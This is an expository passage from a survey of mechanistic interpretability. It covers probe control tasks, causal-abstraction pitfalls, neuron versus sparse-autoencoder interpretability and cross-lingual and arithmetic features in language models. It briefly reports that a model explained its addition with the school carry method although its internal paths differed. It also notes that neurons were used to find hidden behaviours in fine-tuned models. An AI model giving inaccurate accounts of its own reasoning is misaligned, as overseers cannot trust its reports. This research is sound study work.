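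Suppose an MLP probe gets 97% accuracy on real labels and 92% on random ones, while a linear probe gets 96% and 71%. The linear probe's result is better evidence because its selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, is 25 points, compared with 5 for the MLP probe. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy on part-of-speech labels.

Random labels are not always a fair comparison. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task. The ideal control probe therefore only memorises each word's label, which is a different task from labelling words in real text.

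*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. A probe that works by prompting the model got 74.48% on random labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective of the probes tested, but other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. A control task requires only the word's identity, which the activations already encode, so success on random labels doesn't necessarily mean that the probe memorised them.

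A control is more useful if it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test this, one control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, so position alone does not explain their performance. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

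### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Interventions are a stronger test because they change what the model does. Adding California features made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento", whereas a random network has no ability to name capitals that an intervention could redirect. However, some interventions depend on a mapping that researchers train until the intervention works, so the success may come from the mapping rather than the model.

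This can happen in causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Take the prompt "Ana and Ben went out. Ben gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Ana". The algorithm might have a variable that records whether the giver was named first or second. Researchers test for it in these steps:

1. They choose an invertible mapping $\phi$ that turns an activation into new coordinates, and they reserve some of these for the variable.
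2. They run the model on two prompts and replace the reserved coordinates of one with those of the other.
3. They use $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into an activation and let the model finish.
4. They adjust $\phi$ until the model's answers agree as often as possible with those the algorithm would give after the same swap, then test it on new pairs of prompts.

If $\phi$ is a rotation, it can only choose which directions to swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on $\phi$, researchers can match practically any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at each layer, every possible answer has some activation that leads to it. Each activation then identifies its input, so the mapping can look up the variable's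 value from the activation. On the way back, it can select an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice. They used a small invertible network as the mapping and tested the algorithm for prompts like the one about Ana and Ben on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The interventions worked 100% of the time on models with random weights, which can't do the task. But with linear mappings on the 410-million-parameter model, the success rate roughly followed the model's own progress during training and came close to perfect only at the end.

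This suggests allowing only linear mappings, but that restriction needs a justification because some networks use nonlinear representations, which a linear test would miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no pretrained language model was then known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly. This makes the restriction reasonable but doesn't prove it right.

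Another safeguard is to test the mapping on new data, since a mapping that has captured a general variable should still work there. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping failed.

Even linear mappings can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, trained one to make the subject's gender control whether Pythia 1B prefers a singular or plural verb, as if "the woman next to the counter" required "are". English has no such rule. Suppose an activation is a pair $(g, n)$, where $g$ is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model picks a plural verb whenever $n$ is positive. Both subjects are singular, so $n=-1$ for each. Now use the linear mapping

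$$\phi(g,n) = (g,\; n-g)$$

The mapping takes "man" from $(-1,-1)$ to $(-1,0)$. Replacing the first coordinate with that of "woman" gives $(1,0)$, which maps back to $(1,1)$, and the model now outputs "are". The mapping has linked a direction that only encodes gender to one that controls the verb, although the model itself never links them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

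They found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A plausible algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. Replacing its value in 27 + 64, which needs a carry, with its value from 18 + 11, which doesn't, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear mapping slightly more flexible than a rotation found two dimensions in which such swaps worked well. Yet removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model might have a backup mechanism, but it evidently doesn't need these two dimensions to add.

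The researchers compared the parasite cases with real subject-verb agreement. In real agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also steered the verb, and ordinary inputs already lay in the region that produces the right verb form. In the parasite cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that steered the output.

### Which findings these tests weaken

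The share of SAE features with clear descriptions is poor evidence of learned concepts, though researchers often cite it as evidence that SAEs work. A single dictionary is also an unreliable basis for counting a model's features or deciding where one ends and another begins. Probe accuracies without a control and intervention scores that rely on a fitted mapping are not sufficient evidence on their own.

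Many findings from earlier sections don't depend on any of these. The nonlinear probes for the Othello board did far better than their random-network baseline. The modular addition network performed better when only the ten proposed directions were left in its MLP activations, which would be very unlikely if the decomposition were due to chance. Yang and colleagues patched the outputs of whole attention heads in Llama3-70B, so the roles they found could not have come from a fitted mapping. The J-lens vector swaps are also fairly safe, because Gurnee and colleagues computed the vectors from average effects on ordinary text and did not train them to make the swaps succeed.

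The Texas experiment is in between. Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features by hand and adjusted how strongly to add them, which gave them some freedom to find a version that worked. But their prediction was specific, and answers such as "Sacramento" and "Atlanta" are hard to get by accident. Repeating the experiment with transcoders trained from different seeds would test whether the result depends on one particular set of learned features.

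A random network is also a fairly easy baseline for testing whether a model has learned a rule, because trained networks differ from random ones in many ways, including having learned statistics about which words occur together. Li and Webb made a more demanding comparison between trained networks that did about equally well on ordinary test puzzles but responded very differently to steering.

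## Single neurons as units of meaning

The features in a learned dictionary depend partly on the random seed of the network that learned them. A model's own neurons don't have this problem, because researchers can examine them without training a second network. If single neurons corresponded to concepts, they would be a safer starting point than an SAE. Researchers studied neurons first, largely gave up on them, and returned to them in 2025 and 2026 with better tools.

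### What triggers a neuron and what it promotes

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, sampled 160 neurons, ten from each layer of a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They recorded how strongly each neuron activated on every prefix of every training sentence (the first word, the first two words, and so on). For each neuron, a graduate student read the 25 prefixes that activated it most and described any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. The student also classified each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a topic.

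The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the openings. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For instance, one neuron in the first layer responded to openings that ended in "substitutes". Semantic patterns dominated from layer 10 upwards. A neuron in layer 13 responded to openings that ended partway through a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. The openings that activated each of these neurons shared little wording, so the upper neurons had some of the invariance that an abstraction needs.

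To see which tokens each neuron promotes, Geva and colleagues multiplied its output vector by the model's final matrix to rank the possible next tokens. They then compared the top token with the one that followed the neuron's strongest opening. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11 the match rate climbed to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still low. A few neurons' top tokens matched much more often. One neuron in layer 15 promotes "each", which followed 68% of its 50 strongest openings, including "But when bees and wasps resemble".

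A single neuron rarely determined a layer's output. On a typical input, 10–50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any of its neurons.

The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so many neurons matched more than one pattern even among their 25 strongest openings, though some patterns overlapped. For example, the openings for one neuron in layer 6 shared both a military topic and a final word, "base" or "bases". Requiring three openings per pattern guards against coincidences among randomly chosen sentences, but it doesn't show whether any other direction in activation space would also have produced patterns.

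### Why researchers turned to dictionaries

Other neurons were much harder to describe. In the one-layer transformer that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites). Raters in that study scored neurons on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got zero because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

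One possible explanation was superposition, in which features share neurons. A single neuron's activity can then mix several features, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the features first. This view is still common. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues named polysemantic neurons as the first obstacle to reading a network's weights directly.

### Finding a fact and changing it

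If MLP layers are memories, it should be possible to find a particular fact in one and change it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues tried this on GPT models. They added noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave its location as Seattle, and then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, made the correct answer much more likely again.

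They then edited an MLP output matrix $W$ in that region. Leaving out a correction that protects other facts, and taking the subject's key $k$ to have length 1, the edit is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + (v_{\text{new}} - Wk)\,k^{\top}$$

This adds one more product to the associative memory described earlier. The new matrix returns exactly $v_{\text{new}}$ for key $k$, and its output for any other key changes in proportion to that key's overlap with $k$.

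The edits often worked, but a successful edit can't show that the layer held the old fact, because the formula gives $W_{\text{new}}k = v_{\text{new}}$ for every matrix $W$, including a random one that stores nothing. In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether the restoration experiment predicted which layer was best to edit, and found almost no relationship. Some layers were easier to edit than others, largely regardless of where the experiment had located the fact.

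The residual stream makes this less surprising. Suppose the early layers give "Paris" a lead of 3 points over "Rome". An edit in a later layer that adds 5 points to "Rome" puts it 2 points ahead without changing the weights that produced "Paris". Restoring activations shows where information about the answer passes through on its way to the output, and editing shows where new information can be added. Neither shows that the fact is stored in one place, and later work on single neurons suggests that facts are usually spread out.

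### Neurons and dictionaries on the same tests

Researchers had rarely checked whether learned features were better than the neurons they replaced. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared MLP neurons, SAEs and transcoders on five models using SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Neurons and SAEs scored in a similar range on all eight measures. People who inspected the features by hand also recognized concepts about as easily in neurons as in SAE features.

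One of the tests trains small classifiers on the features and measures how accurately they predict properties such as sentiment in new text. These are the results for a middle layer of two of the models:

| Features | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| All MLP neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Only the ten strongest neurons on each token | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Randomly initialised model | 0.798 | 0.837 |

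Neurons score close to SAEs on this test, but so does a random model that has learned nothing, and it outscores the trained model's ten strongest neurons. Another test measures how many features a simple concept, such as a word starting with "S", splits into. Neurons showed almost no splitting and SAEs showed some, but the random models also showed almost none. These scores are therefore good reason not to assume that SAEs are better, but only weak evidence that neurons represent concepts.

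Ye and colleagues also looked for neurons that resembled the features of a transcoder and found that most of the features had no close counterpart. They suspect that the transcoder creates features the original layer doesn't have, but superposition would also produce this result, because a real feature spread across many neurons wouldn't resemble any one of them.

### A circuit of 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues provided stronger evidence because they tested how neurons affect a model's output. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". Some openings put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They estimated each neuron's effect in Llama 3.1 8B by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two openings by the output's sensitivity to that neuron. They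 kept the neurons with the largest effects and replaced all other neurons' activations with averages.

The measure of success is how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survives. If $m$ is the score of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}}-m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m_{\text{none}}$ comes from a run with all the neurons averaged. If the full model has a margin of 4, the fully averaged one has a margin of 0.5 and the circuit has a margin of 3.9, faithfulness is 3.4/3.5, or 97%. Arora and colleagues also ran the opposite test, averaging only the circuit's neurons to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, with a neuron counted separately at each position in the sentence.

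Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAEs, mostly because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after the output matrix, instead of the neurons' activations. Suppose changing a sentence's subject from singular to plural changes only one neuron's activation. The output matrix multiplies that change by the neuron's output vector, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all of them nonzero. Reproducing the neuron's effect then requires a large share of the 4,096 output coordinates. In the experiments, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed most of the remaining gap with SAEs.

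The small circuit shows that few neurons matter for choosing between "is" and "are", but those neurons may have other roles on other text. Arora and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each type of sentence, so the size of the circuits alone can't establish that one "plural" state serves every type.

Arora and colleagues' version of the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas bears more directly on abstraction. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer. They didn't use a transcoder, so the two-step route in Claude 3.5 Haiku is much less likely to have been an artefact of one. However, the two studies examined different models, so their agreement supports two-step recall in general but not the particular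 features in Claude.

### The claim that networks are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went much further. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons are its legible parts and do not need to be untangled with a second model first. Cammarata had helped find some of the best-known polysemantic neurons in image models, and now argues that researchers misread them.

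Its main figure for language models concerns poles instead of whole neurons. A SwiGLU neuron can either add or subtract its output vector, and each sign is one pole. (Even this is a simplification. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, distinguish four combinations of signs, because Swish is slightly negative for moderately negative inputs. A gate reading of −1 and a second reading of −10 give (−0.27)(−10) = 2.7, a positive activation with the gate nearly closed.)

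In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent disorder to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron also starts to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only that the neuron detects "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

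Superposition favours combining features that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related, while recursive generalization predicts that small steps connect everything a neuron responds to. Such steps are easy to invent afterwards, because most pairs of concepts are linked by some chain of associations, and a person or an AI agent looking for one will usually find it. Watching neurons during training gives better evidence. Cammarata retrained the old image model InceptionV1, followed its least legible neurons and found that they came to respond to adjacent concepts one step at a time. Comparing these steps with randomly chosen ones would strengthen the evidence further.

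Even where the chain is real, the neuron need not represent an abstraction. A neuron that responds to "iy" and to "do it yourself" adds a multiple of the same vector in both cases, although the two share no concept that a later layer could use. Knowing how a neuron came to respond to different inputs makes it easier to understand, but doesn't mean that it represents a single concept.

Cammarata also trained InceptionV1 again from scratch with one layer cut from 480 neurons to 10, according to 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press report on the essay. Each of the ten neurons had a clear but broader role, although superposition might lead one to expect neurons that mix unrelated features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings took over from ten detectors for curves at different angles.

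This result is striking, but it tests superposition less severely than it seems to. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues used superposition only when features were rarely active. Curves and circles occur in almost every photograph, so the theory gives little reason to expect superposition there. A language model's features for chess openings would be a harder test because they would rarely be active.

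### Descriptions that predict a neuron's behaviour

In a companion study in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about language models more precisely, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

First, to test how many activations the model needs, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass through the model, which raised the loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 (in natural logarithms), the probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6% on average, a modest but not negligible drop given how many activations were removed.

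To find out what the strong activations do, they then traced which earlier neurons caused each one and which later neurons it affected, and grouped activations with similar traces into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was by far the most causally important. This is a better way to count a neuron's functions than reading a list of texts, because two uses that look different may have the same effect on the rest of the network. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that they consider genuinely polysemantic.

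Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and separate tests checked how good the descriptions were. A judge model given only a neuron's description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the descriptions "Colorado" and "western American states" would both do well against random text, and only passages about places like Utah or Wyoming would separate them. Most of the activations the judge predicts could also be false, even with 95% accuracy. If a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every activation it correctly predicts.

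Other tests were harder to pass. When the judge used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulation undid 73% of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron. The agents also wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the descriptions merely summarised a few examples.

Most of this evidence concerns the highest 3% and lowest 3% of a neuron's activations, where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect.

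### Why random directions are the right comparison

Single neurons are special only if they are easier to describe than arbitrary combinations of neurons, which they may not be. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study of vision models by Szegedy and colleagues, in which single neurons seemed no more interpretable than random combinations. Tigges and colleagues therefore included random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute.

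Such a baseline takes a random direction in the space of a layer's activations, treats it as if it were a neuron, and repeats the analysis. A simple calculation shows why a random direction can look meaningful. If 1,000 neurons usually have activations of about 0.1 in size, and each activation is multiplied by +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically around 3. If one neuron with a positive sign jumps to 20 on text about Colorado, the sum rises by about 20. Texts about Colorado will then be among the strongest examples for the random direction, along with texts that cause similar jumps in other neurons.

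A reader of the top few examples for a random direction might well find a clear pattern. Unlike a neuron, though, the direction would have many unrelated patterns, one for each neuron that can dominate it. The useful comparison is therefore how many patterns each has, or how accurately one short description predicts all the strong activations. Clear descriptions of neurons are not enough on their own, for the same reason that clear descriptions of SAE features turned out to be weak evidence.

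### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons start from the texts that trigger them. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, started from the output vector instead and read it with the J-lens. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its triggers, it is a textbook polysemantic neuron, but in both cases it adds "John". An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't include the name. Anyone looking only at positive activations would also have missed it, because "John" appears only when the neuron's activation is negative and it subtracts its output vector.

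The earlier result that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases depends on this change of perspective. It is only weak evidence of how many unrelated situations activate a neuron. A neuron with one clear output also isn't necessarily an abstraction. The "John" neuron may represent a word rather than a concept, since the apostle and the software share only a name.

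A neuron's input and output directions are often related, though. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* compares the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models. Neurons that add more of the direction they detect are most common in the early and middle layers, while later layers contain more neurons that reduce it. These neurons strengthen or weaken information already in the residual stream instead of looking up new information.

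Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This matters for abstraction because a state can serve many later components only if they all read it the same way. The finding also fits the view of the residual stream as a shared channel.

Their work on facts helps explain the trouble with editing. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so there was no single neuron to find. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This fits the earlier suggestion that the contributions of general-purpose neurons add up to the answer.

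The result counts against a memory like the one Garcia and colleagues constructed, at least as the main mechanism for these facts. In that memory, each hidden unit's output vector mixes the answers to many unrelated facts, so it would rarely have a readable meaning. Some of the relatedness is unavoidable, since neurons that help produce "Paris" must on balance push the output towards "Paris". But most of them apparently do so through output vectors with a readable meaning, when an unreadable mixture could have had the same effect.

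Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If one neuron held all the model's information about whether a text is harmful, a trained classifier would do little better than that neuron. The gap suggests that broad concepts like this one are spread over several neurons, even if each neuron is readable. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to look for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

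### More neurons in larger models

The sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to their study, repeated the sparsity measurements on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

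The share of neurons fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs went up. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which are models without experts:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
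| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have a single function. A larger model may use more concepts for each token, with a separate neuron for each concept. But it suggests that such neurons wouldn't make a large model easy to interpret, since nobody can follow 286,000 of them for every token.

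The experiment that found 200 neurons were enough for verb agreement measured something different, so its result doesn't contradict these numbers. Arora and colleagues tested a single choice between two verb forms and replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages, which preserves whatever the paired sentences have in common. The 23-model study set the other neurons to zero and required the model to predict every token in ordinary text almost as well as before. So a model can use few neurons for each distinction and still need many to write a sentence.

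The reply also counted again the neurons in the model that Tigges and colleagues had used. They had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8%, and had left another expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting that expert raises the share to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them, still a smaller share than any of the Gemma 3 models needed.

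Part of the difference may come from the router. Suppose a neuron responds to any capitalised word, but the router sends its expert only French text. The examples that activate it most will all be French names, so the neuron will look more specific than it is. To check for this effect in two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for clustering similar items. Neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's. So in those models, much of the apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens first.

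It is real, because a neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends. But the router then does part of the work of recognising the concept, so a description of the neuron alone overstates the neuron's role. The check has not yet covered the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the effect could be weaker there.

Neuron descriptions may also be less complete for dense models. Good descriptions of roughly the strongest 6% of a neuron's activations may cover most of what matters in a model that needs about a tenth of its neurons at a time. Gemma 3 needs between a fifth and two-fifths of its neurons at a time, so the same descriptions would miss most of the activations it relies on, though perhaps not most of their combined effect.

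### What counts as one job

Estimates of the interpretable share rose from 1.7% of neurons in 2023 to about 90% of poles in 2026, but the models, the tools and the question being asked all changed in between. Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, the essay describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines.

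Imagine a similar neuron that also has a strong negative pole for cake recipes, and whose output promotes "ship" at one pole and "flour" at the other. Reasonable rules give very different verdicts on it:

| What the researcher counts | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The 25 strongest positive activations | One job, the Titanic |
| Strong activations, each pole separately | Two clean poles with one job each |
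| Strong activations, whole neuron | Two unrelated jobs |
| Weaker positive activations as well | One job with offshoots, or several jobs |
| Unrelated concepts written at the same time | None, since the neuron never adds "ship" and "flour" together |

Counting poles instead of neurons is enough to change the figure noticeably. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, each pole has one main job in only 81% of neurons. Most of those neurons would still have two jobs, one at each pole, and older studies would have called them polysemantic. Separating the poles is reasonable, since later layers can distinguish an added vector from a subtracted one, but it means the new figure can't be compared directly with the old ones.

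Cammarata points out that closely related idioms in two languages could count as one thing or two, but considers this much less important than why they share a neuron. That is fair for a researcher who wants to understand a circuit, but the grouping is crucial to the question of abstraction. A neuron that responds to an idiom in both languages may represent its meaning, while one that responds to the Titanic and to steam engines may represent the period, the subject of ships or just a set of words that often appear together. To tell which, researchers have to vary one of these while holding the others fixed and check how later layers use the result.

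Linsefors has theoretical reasons for expecting little superposition among MLP neurons, and the measurements of modes and outputs also suggest this. The 90% figure adds less support because its criterion is so flexible. inneratom-ai plans to test it with a labelling study. If the raters also see random directions, without knowing which ones are random, the study could show how much of the 90% comes from the neurons and how much from the raters' readiness to find a common theme.

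## Reuse across tasks, languages and models

A lookup table can do well on almost any single task, but the number of entries grows quickly as tasks multiply. Suppose a model knows ten relations, such as opposites and synonyms, for 1,000 concepts in three languages. Storing every combination takes 30,000 entries. If the model first turns words into concepts that all three languages share, it needs 16,000 entries, of which 10,000 store the relations and 6,000 turn words into concepts and back. With only one relation, separate tables take 3,000 entries and the shared scheme takes 7,000. Sharing therefore saves space only when a model has many uses for the same concepts, as a language model does, unlike a network trained on one kind of puzzle.

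Finding the same state used in several tasks is good evidence of an abstraction when the tasks share a concept. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found, however, is used in two tasks that share a word but no concept.

### Opposites in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced each answer with the transcoder method described earlier. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features detected the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark, and determined the language in which the model wrote "large".

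The researchers then swapped each ingredient separately:

| Features they removed | Features they added | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the question |
| Size, at the word "small" | Heat, from an English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the question |
| The language of the question | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

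The first two swaps are the most informative, because features taken from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese. However, the synonym features had to be set to six times their normal strength, which suggests that they didn't fit naturally into the computation. The swap began to work at a similar strength in every language, about four times normal.

Lindsey and colleagues compare the features for opposites and synonyms to function vectors, which change with a question's format. The three prompts all had the same format, so the swaps are evidence that the features are invariant across languages, but they don't test invariance across formats.

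The sharing was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three pruned graphs. English also seems to be the default output, which the model has to override to answer in another language. The shared features for largeness have stronger direct links to the English words than to words in other languages. One feature for English quotation marks mainly suppresses another feature that promotes "large" in French and similar languages and makes it less likely in English.

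One example about opposites doesn't show how common such sharing is, so the researchers also translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If a paragraph activates 100 features in English and 100 in French, with 60 in common, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline, since some features are active on almost any text. Overlap was high in the middle layers and low at both ends of the network, where the model handles particular words. It was also higher than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model.

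*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) supports the separation between shared content and language-specific output. It found that a small set of features in the final layers reads out the language from information already present in the first layers. Changing these features made models write in a different language. This may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept writing fluent Spanish after Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-lens. The choice of output language could depend on features that the J-lens doesn't pick up, although nobody has compared these features with the J-lens in one model.

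### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers in two ways at once. Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features involved by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recording which sums activated each feature. For 36 + 59, they found two paths:

- **Approximate size.** Features for adding something near 57 feed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92".
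- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 9 feed into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

Of the nearby numbers ending in 5 (85, 95 and 105), 95 is the closest to 92. The method works as long as the approximate path is off by less than five, and it needs no separate step for carrying the one. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method, including the carry, although its graph contained the same two paths. The modular addition network described earlier also narrowed down the answer with several partial constraints, but used circles instead of ranges and digits.

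The feature for adding 6 and 9 also became active in texts that contain no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, one measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a business table, costs rose from $26,880 to $35,820 from one row to the next, so the thousands increased by 9, from 26 to 35. A list of scientific references included an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the article's year of publication was 1959 + 36, or 1995.

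The researchers tested the last case by replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model is adding last digits. The references contain nothing that looks like a sum, and a memorised citation would not change by exactly three years, the difference between 6 + 9 and 9 + 9.

The feature therefore meets both halves of the definition of an abstraction. But it represents one entry in a memorised ten-by-ten table, so it would be a mistake to treat tables and abstractions as alternatives. The table becomes general because the model can detect that a reference list requires it. How the model does this is still unknown.

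The model can also use the result of a sum for different purposes. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but they also feed into features that use 9 as an intermediate step, and the model correctly answers 27. Other features indicate that the expression isn't finished. This evidence comes from the graph, so it is more tentative than the evidence from the citation experiment.

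### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had given an account of arithmetic that sounds much less flattering. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on bare problems such as "226 – 68 =". They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

In Llama 3 8B, probes could read the correct answer only at the last position and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. Patching and ablation showed that about 200 MLP neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of these later layers were enough for most of the model's performance on one arithmetic operation. The researchers plotted when each neuron was active and what it promoted. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and promotes numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is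 even, or when a number is in a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind.

Each neuron contributes only a little. For the problem 226 – 68, suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8. Only the correct answer, 158, gets all three points.

To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues ablated all neurons that shared a rule. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and usually fell less on other problems. They also used only the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons the model would need to solve it. Ablating those neurons reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

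On problems the model got wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer less total support than on problems it got right, even though slightly more neurons matched. In Pythia 6.9B, which researchers can examine at many stages of training, the rules developed gradually. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, or that a cleaner algorithm later replaced them, as one did when the small modular addition network grokked.

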